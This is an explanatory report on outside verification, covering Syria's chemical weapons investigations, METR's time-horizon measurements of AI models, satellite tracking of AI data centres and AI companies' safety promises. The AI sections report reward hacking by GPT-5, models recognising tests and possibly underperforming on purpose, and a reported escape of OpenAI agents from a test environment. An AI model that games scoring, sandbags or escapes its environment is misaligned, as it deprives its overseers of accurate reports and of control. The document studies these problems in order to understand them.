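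In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon in Douma. Two of the organisation's inspectors had objected, and their documents leaked. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the two cylinders there, thought their condition did not fit the damage to the roofs. He judged it more likely that someone had placed them by hand. Brendan Whelan, who had worked on the first draft of the report, complained that senior staff had removed important doubts. He said the laboratories had found only traces of chlorinated chemicals, which might have come from ordinary sources. Toxicologists the team consulted in June 2018 had also said that victims who collapsed together and foamed at the mouth did not look like those poisoned by chlorine, which usually gives people time to flee.

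WikiLeaks and a group of British academics published the documents, and José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, called for the inspectors to be heard. Some of these critics also claimed that rebels had staged the attack. The leaks are good evidence that the organisation handled disagreement badly, but much weaker evidence that the attack was staged. Those who claim it was staged also have to explain how the victims died.

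The OPCW replied in 2020 that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding team and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis. The first point was a weak reply because Henderson's argument did not depend on whether he belonged to the team. The second was stronger because the team had since consulted engineers in three countries who found the damage consistent with falling cylinders.

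A separate OPCW team re-examined the attack and published its findings in January 2023. It studied about 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and modelled the impacts of the two cylinders and the spread of the gas. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people whom it could name. On the symptoms, it found that a cylinder emptying through the roof could have filled the building with enough chlorine to overcome people very quickly. The team also asked for evidence that the attack was staged and received nothing concrete. Critics reply that the organisation was judging its own work.

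The cylinders were the main physical evidence, but nobody can examine them again. The inspectors had left them in Syria, under the control of the government accused of the attack. In 2021 that government said Israeli missiles had destroyed them, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

After that government fell, several medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP in January 2025 that security officials had pressed them to deny the attack. Russia and Syria had presented such denials in 2018 as proof that nothing had happened. The new statements also suited the people in power, but they remove some of the main evidence for the staging theory. The helicopter explanation is now much more likely than the alternative, but Henderson's questions deserved a public technical answer years earlier.

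### What inspectors found after December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors into places the old government had hidden. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones may have had a role in the programme. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them, along with thousands of pages of documents.

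Syria's mission to the organisation counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 ground-launched munitions like those used at Ghouta, according to Fenix Insight. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council the rockets were of the Ghouta type. Human Rights Watch had relied in 2013 on the lack of any sign that rebels owned such rockets, but inspectors now had a stock of them from the former government's programme.

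The finds also support work by Bellingcat, the group Higgins founded in 2014. Bellingcat had matched metal fragments from Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun to the Syrian air force's M4000 bomb, partly by using a diagram that Russia had published. The OPCW later identified the same bomb at Ltamenah. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that inspectors have now found bombs that match those used in both towns.

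In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, adds that the teams found hexamine. Syria had used it as an additive in its sarin, and earlier investigators had treated it as a marker of government-made sarin. Hexamine has ordinary uses, such as camping fuel, but the teams found it beside sarin ingredients and mixing equipment.

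Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had assigned blame too quickly and called for careful checks. The new government does have an interest in discrediting the old one, and its cooperation makes a planted discovery possible, though planting dozens of specialised munitions and thousands of pages of matching records would be difficult.

None of this shows where the Ghouta rockets were launched from, and the published finds settle nothing about Douma's cylinders. Some evidence has gone missing even under the new authorities, who are investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Israel bombed other stocks after Assad fell. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said he did not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

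### Sanctions and prosecutions

The outsiders had little influence on the biggest decision about Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes and after a deal between Washington and Moscow. Human Rights Watch published its map of flight paths three days later. Lloyd and Postol's correction followed in January 2014, after the threat of air strikes had passed.

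The main international penalty against Syria followed official findings. After the report on Ltamenah, the OPCW's governing council told Syria to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not, and member states suspended its voting rights in April 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Open-source work may have helped investigators identify munitions, but the governments that imposed sanctions on Syrian officials and scientists had their own intelligence too.

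Watchdogs have had a clearer effect in court. Syrian Archive, which preserves war videos and supplied GPPi with evidence, joined survivors and other groups in filing criminal complaints in Germany, France and Sweden. In November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad and three associates over the chemical attacks of August 2013. France's highest court annulled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he was a serving head of state when it was issued, and judges issued a new one within days. The judges would probably not have issued the warrants if the survivors and groups had not brought them the case.

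Syria has begun making its own arrests. Ynetnews' *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities detained a former colonel, Ahmad Habib Ali, who they say managed sarin stocks and supervised the production of about 20 bombs. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that 18 suspects have been arrested over the programme.

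Abdulghany's network supplied many of the reports in GPPi's count, but in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (2026) he argues that prosecutors should charge nobody with a chemical weapons crime unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. For most of the 349 attacks, GPPi can offer a date, a place and a type of munition that points to the government. Prosecutors also need to know who gave the order, and that information is more likely to be in the documents that inspectors are now scanning.

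## Testing AI models through public access

Outsiders who test AI models have an advantage over the groups that studied Iran's centrifuge halls or Syria's rockets, because AI companies sell access to their models. Anyone with an account can send requests of their choice to a released model and read the answers. Testers with this *black-box access* cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data or the company's records.

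Patient testers can still learn a lot through public access. They can give a model the same task many times and count the successes, reword a request it refused, and put identical questions to a rival company's model. Other people can then repeat the test, which isn't possible with an alleged gas attack.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, and argues that this is not enough. A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and the model can do harm while outsiders have no way to test it. Black-box tests also don't show how well the company protects the weights from theft, or how it decides that a model is safe to release. Several of the paper's authors work for groups that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in asking for deeper access,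 but the gaps they list are real.

When a released model refuses a dangerous request, an outside tester usually cannot tell whether the model's training made it refuse or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters because the company's own staff may use the model without the filter.

Public access also leaves testers dependent on the company that runs the model. When METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, revised its measurements in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Tests of a hosted model also run on the company's computers, so the company could in principle read the questions. Open-weight models avoid both problems because anyone can download them and run them elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

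### Terms of service and safe harbours

Companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, but researchers have to try in order to test whether the safeguards work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. They add that researchers who depend on a company's systems have a reason to avoid findings that might lead to their losing access later.

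The usual proposal is a *safe harbour*, a promise to protect researchers who follow agreed rules. Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 call for one by Longpre and colleagues. A useful safe harbour would have to rule out both lawsuits and account closures, because a promise not to sue does little for testers who have lost access. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to protect good-faith research, but only if it follows established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", which could let people escape responsibility for harm by calling their work research.

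Someone would then have to decide what counts as good faith. If the company decides, testers again depend on its permission. A legal protection would be harder to withdraw, but it would not by itself make a company show anyone its unreleased models.

Legal protection would not pay for the testing either. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams were at most partly independent if they designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data or model access. In a joint exercise between government AI institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows that Kenya ran a model.

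### How METR measures a time horizon

METR produces the best-known outside measurement of released models. The measurement requires only the ability to run a model on a set of tasks, though METR says AI companies have helped by giving it access and tokens (the units in which they meter a model's use). METR's staff also review internal company data, as in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

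A model's *time horizon* measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it works. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. These are some of them:

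| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it |

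METR timed skilled people as they attempted the tasks. The first study drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If a task has no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Each model then tries each task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

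log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR finds the values of h and β that best match a given model's results. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Solving for the chance of success gives:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons were about five times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with that β would have an 88 percent chance of completing a task a tenth as long as its 50 percent horizon, and a 12 percent chance of completing one ten times as long as that horizon.

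A model with a 50 percent chance of success on average can still consistently succeed or fail on particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

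### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which METR later revised to an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The average doubling time over those 20 months follows from the two figures:

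log₂(27 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.75 doublings

20 months ÷ 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months per doubling

That is much faster than the doubling every seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Kinniment and colleagues give an even faster recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours in 20 months.

But the choice of tasks affects the trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent and one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. The new set also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster. METR considers the new set an improvement, and most of the revised figures fell within its earlier margins of error.

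The larger set soon had too few hard tasks as well. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart. After correcting a modelling mistake in early March, it put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

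Comparing figures across these task sets can be misleading. The best model in February, Opus 4.6, scored 12 hours, and the best in November scored 27. That is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months, which would be a sharp slowdown. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6 should have scored about five hours on the November tasks. Either the old tasks overstated its abilities, or the new ones measure something a little different. The seismologists had the same problem when they applied a formula fitted in Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan.

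*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard the figures were to interpret at the time. In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, the result for Opus 4.6 made that forecast seem much too conservative to her, but the November figure was close to it.

### Cheating and a suspicious score

A model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, for example by producing an output that passes the check but doesn't solve the problem. This is called *reward hacking*. METR uses keyword searches and AI reviewers to flag possible cases, then several people check them and correct the scores so that cheating isn't mistaken for skill.

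METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating by GPT-5. METR found these cases by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. It did this work before OpenAI released the model, with access that the public did not have. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and METR said the answers made it more confident in the results.

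Outsiders can also find suspicious results in a released model, though they may not be able to explain them. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, so a company could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. In March, METR (2026) recalculated models' time horizons without the public tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

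A few research-engineering tasks caused nearly all of the drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, because Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, and because a handful of tasks can change a time horizon substantially. That conclusion is reasonable, but confirming it would require inspecting the training data, which nobody can do with only black-box access.

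### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises it is being tested. It may then follow its rules more carefully than in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. METR's tasks are self-contained, precisely worded and automatically scored. This makes them fair but unlike most real work, so a capable model could plausibly recognise them as tests.

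An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, much as a site's owners may clean it before an inspection. When Iraq took journalists around parts of Tuwaitha, they saw what the government had chosen to show them. A model has less information than a government that knows when visitors are coming, because it can detect a test only from the text it receives. Testers can disguise a test as an ordinary request and run it thousands of times.

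A cleaned site, however, may keep traces. The soil at Birjinni still held sarin's breakdown products almost four years after the attack. The closest equivalent in an AI model is its written reasoning. METR used GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But companies may not show outsiders the full reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

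Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes some results more trustworthy than others. If a model completes a ten-hour task without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it noticed the test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back. In tests of conduct, good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because the model may behave well only because it noticed the test. However, a model may also misbehave because it treats an artificial scenario as a game.

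### Criticisms of the time horizon

Many complaints about the chart are about how people use it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected that social media posts were stretching a result about software tasks to cover thinking in general. According to Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR agrees that people are "reading too much into the graph". METR says its follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

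The human times also need careful interpretation, because METR's testers start each task with little context, like new employees. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone new to the project.

Success on neat tasks may not carry over to messier ones. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but were improving at a similar rate on both kinds. METR has since added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design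 new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

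Naam (2026) makes the most sweeping criticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI's figure was therefore about 12 minutes.

The gap is probably real but smaller than that. Naam estimated the horizons from a different index of AI ability, not METR's measurements. He also acknowledges the objection that some tasks in the company data may be impossible. At least one person had completed each of METR's original tasks, but employees can give a model a job that nobody could finish. If more than a fifth of the jobs were impossible, no model could reach an 80 percent success rate at any task length. Still, anyone who uses the chart to predict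 when AI will take over research should first explain Naam's comparison.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found faults in the time-horizon curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

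METR has published some of the toughest checks on its own numbers. In March 2026, it issued a correction that lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It also warned that errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans had probably inflated the estimates for the best models, perhaps by about 30 percent.

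In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found an error with the opposite effect. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting those failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but change the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the trend too.

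### Who uses the measurements

Official bodies consult this work. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI's abilities and risks. METR also provides technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under EU law, and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. The time horizon is harder to find in laws. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, for example, identify the most powerful models mainly by how much computing went into training them.

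AI companies can test their own models before anyone else, so they probably learn little about those models from METR's figures that they could not find out themselves. But the figures give everyone a common scale. When OpenAI published data on its internal research tasks in November 2026, it compared those tasks with METR's original set and said its models did worse on its own tasks, which were real work.

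The chart has had its clearest effect on public argument. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the chart as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The campaign also had other evidence, and nobody has shown that a government or an AI company changed a particular decision because of a time horizon.

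Some readers of the chart drew the opposite lesson. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, a possibility the chart does not measure. Nguyen and Fithian presume the chart has also convinced many people that AI will be a profitable investment.

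## Tracking AI data centres and companies' safety promises

METR and other outside testers cannot access a model that an AI company keeps off the market, but the company would struggle to hide the data centre that trains it. The largest data centres can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and in the United States their builders need permits from local authorities. AI companies also publish safety promises, which anyone can compare with their later actions. Outside groups track both the data centres and the promises, mostly without the companies' help.

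### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI keeps an open database of large AI data centres, intended for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Epoch AI finds candidates in news reports, company announcements and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Analysts of nuclear sites such as Natanz rely on similar features.

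When a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's staff searched free images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

Cooling equipment is the most useful feature, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and something has to remove it. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, rows of rectangular chillers stand outside the buildings, each with 24 fans. Epoch has fitted formulas to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat a unit removes from the number and size of its fans. It then calculates the power that goes to the computers, called IT power:

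IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

This step has the widest error. According to the manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch compared the model with other evidence, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data. Epoch more cautiously estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

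Epoch has found an official cooling figure to check against in only two cases. One is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers. Each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

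144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which is a good check on the fan formula but not on how much power the computers inside use.

### From megawatts to chips

At Abilene, Epoch could compare six sources on power, including the chillers, the substations and the gas turbines. They gave between 139 and 190 megawatts for each of the eight buildings, and Epoch settled on 147. About 103 megawatts of that goes to the computers. Epoch believes the chips are recent Nvidia models, which in this type of server are rated at about 1,200 watts each. The rest of the server and other computing equipment raise the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74:

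103,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 watts × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips per building

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting each site's computing power into the equivalent number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Each of the newer chips performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each building has the equivalent of roughly 125,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 127,000 for a building and 1,019,000 for the whole site.

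The chip estimate for Abilene is more reliable than one based on the chillers alone, because Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already reported the power per building. If the power figure had come only from the chillers and had been off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the same calculation would have given between 35,000 and 69,000 chips.

The type of chip is a separate source of error. If nobody has disclosed it, Epoch infers it from the chips the owner had bought by then. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Omaha has about 840, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, because Google uses its own chips there, including some older ones. An analyst who assumed Omaha had the same chips as Abilene would therefore overestimate its computing capacity by nearly half, even with a perfect power estimate.

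Epoch also mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which led its model to estimate 1.5 gigawatts. The mistake was easy to catch because that is far too much for a building of that size, but one that inflated an estimate by 30 percent might have gone unnoticed.

### Checks against disclosed figures

On 10 September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of Abilene's eight buildings, totalling 618 megawatts, had been handed over to the customer. Epoch's figure of 103 megawatts per building gives the same total, but Epoch had used a figure Crusoe reported earlier. Oracle's statement therefore confirms how many buildings were ready and provides little evidence about the cooling model.

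Images are less reliable for dating when a building starts operating. In March 2026, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete to Epoch but had fewer cars parked outside than the first two, which suggested that they were not yet fully running. In late April, Oracle still described only 200 megawatts as operational. Epoch allowed another month and estimated a start date of 23 May. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a Crusoe press release showing that the two buildings were still not online in June, so Epoch's estimate was probably at least a few weeks early.

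Other trackers reach different results. According to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch found that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research company SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The difference is hard to explain because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it. Epoch does publish its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the method explains the energy calculations and not how to analyse the images.

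Epoch AI reports that its database now covers 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are American, partly because many American local governments put permits online. Chinese sites can be difficult to assess because builders often put a roof over the substation. Amazon's standard buildings are difficult even in the United States because they have no obvious fans on the outside. Epoch is extending its coverage abroad, and *AI data centers* lists a November report on a Huawei data centre in China.

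Epoch gets many of its satellite images from Vantor and Airbus. It would lose evidence if the US government asked the satellite companies to withhold images of data centres, as it did with images of the Gulf.

### What a building cannot show

A picture of a data centre does not show who is using the chips or what for. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity under secret contracts. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". It estimates that data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average. Satellite images cannot distinguish power used to train a new model from power used to answer customers.

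Capacity does at least limit how much training a site could do in a given time. Abilene can perform up to 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a training run used 40 percent of Abilene's peak capacity, it would pass that threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 2.02 × 10²¹) ≈ 124,000 seconds

or about 34 hours. China's plutonium supply set a ceiling low enough to rule out 3,000 warheads, but Abilene's ceiling rules out almost nothing. The building cannot show whether a model is dangerous or whether the company tested it carefully, so outsiders have to look at what companies disclose about themselves.

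### How the scorecards work

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only disclosure. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, such as the sources of its training data or the energy it used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36.

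The index depends partly on companies' cooperation. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher, so a low score may mean that a company is secretive or that it was unwilling to fill in the report.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades safety more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded each area from A to F, and the institute averaged the results. The table gives grades from the institute's two-page summary, both overall and for "existential safety", which covers plans for preventing AI from escaping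 human control or causing a catastrophe on a similar scale.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
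| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers include well-known computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, but also the president of Encode, a group that lobbies for AI laws. Like the editors of the Landmine Monitor, some of the reviewers want a particular policy outcome. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that a B and a D were averaged.

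A more basic weakness of the index is that its reviewers mostly grade documents. Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, they ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and praised its broad set of evaluations and its outside testing. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nobody could have checked that environment's security by reading OpenAI's reports.

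The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch in 2024 and tried to reward AI companies for useful actions over good intentions. He listed things the companies should do, such as protecting model weights from theft, decided how much each should count, and scored the companies on them. Readers could see how much each action counted and disagree, but the scores still depended heavily on one person's judgment.

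The Midas Project, a small non-profit founded by Tyler Johnston, looks for a specific promise by a company, then for evidence that the company broke it. The resulting accusations cover much less of a company's conduct than a scorecard does, but the company can answer them, and a regulator could act on them.

### Google's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant new models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had also promised to be open about how they manage severe risks. Journalists and safety groups soon noticed that the model card was missing.

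Google answered that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. This was a weak excuse, since Google had opened the model to free users within days. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it published a six-page card. Critics complained that the card had very little on dangerous capabilities and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's own policy for handling them. Google published a longer technical report in June.

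That August, the campaign group PauseAI organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The promises were voluntary, so no regulator could decide who was right. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests under its safety framework.

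The critics probably led Google to publish more documentation, and to publish it sooner. But Google had said from the start that it would publish a model card, and nothing shows that it changed the model or delayed a release because of the complaints.

### OpenAI and California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and made some of these promises enforceable. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they can largely choose their own rules and may change them later. It also bans misleading statements about compliance. Companies must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from their own use of their models (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes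 New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the Midas Project's first accusation under the law, made in February. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The framework required such models to have extra safeguards against deceiving people or hiding their abilities, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

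OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of working independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

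OpenAI's reading of its framework was possible, but OpenAI explained the rule in the same document that announced the exception, so it looks as though it was fitting the rule to the product. It could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework first, which the law allows. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, promising to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had since released two versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the models' safety documents had no section on any of the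 four categories.

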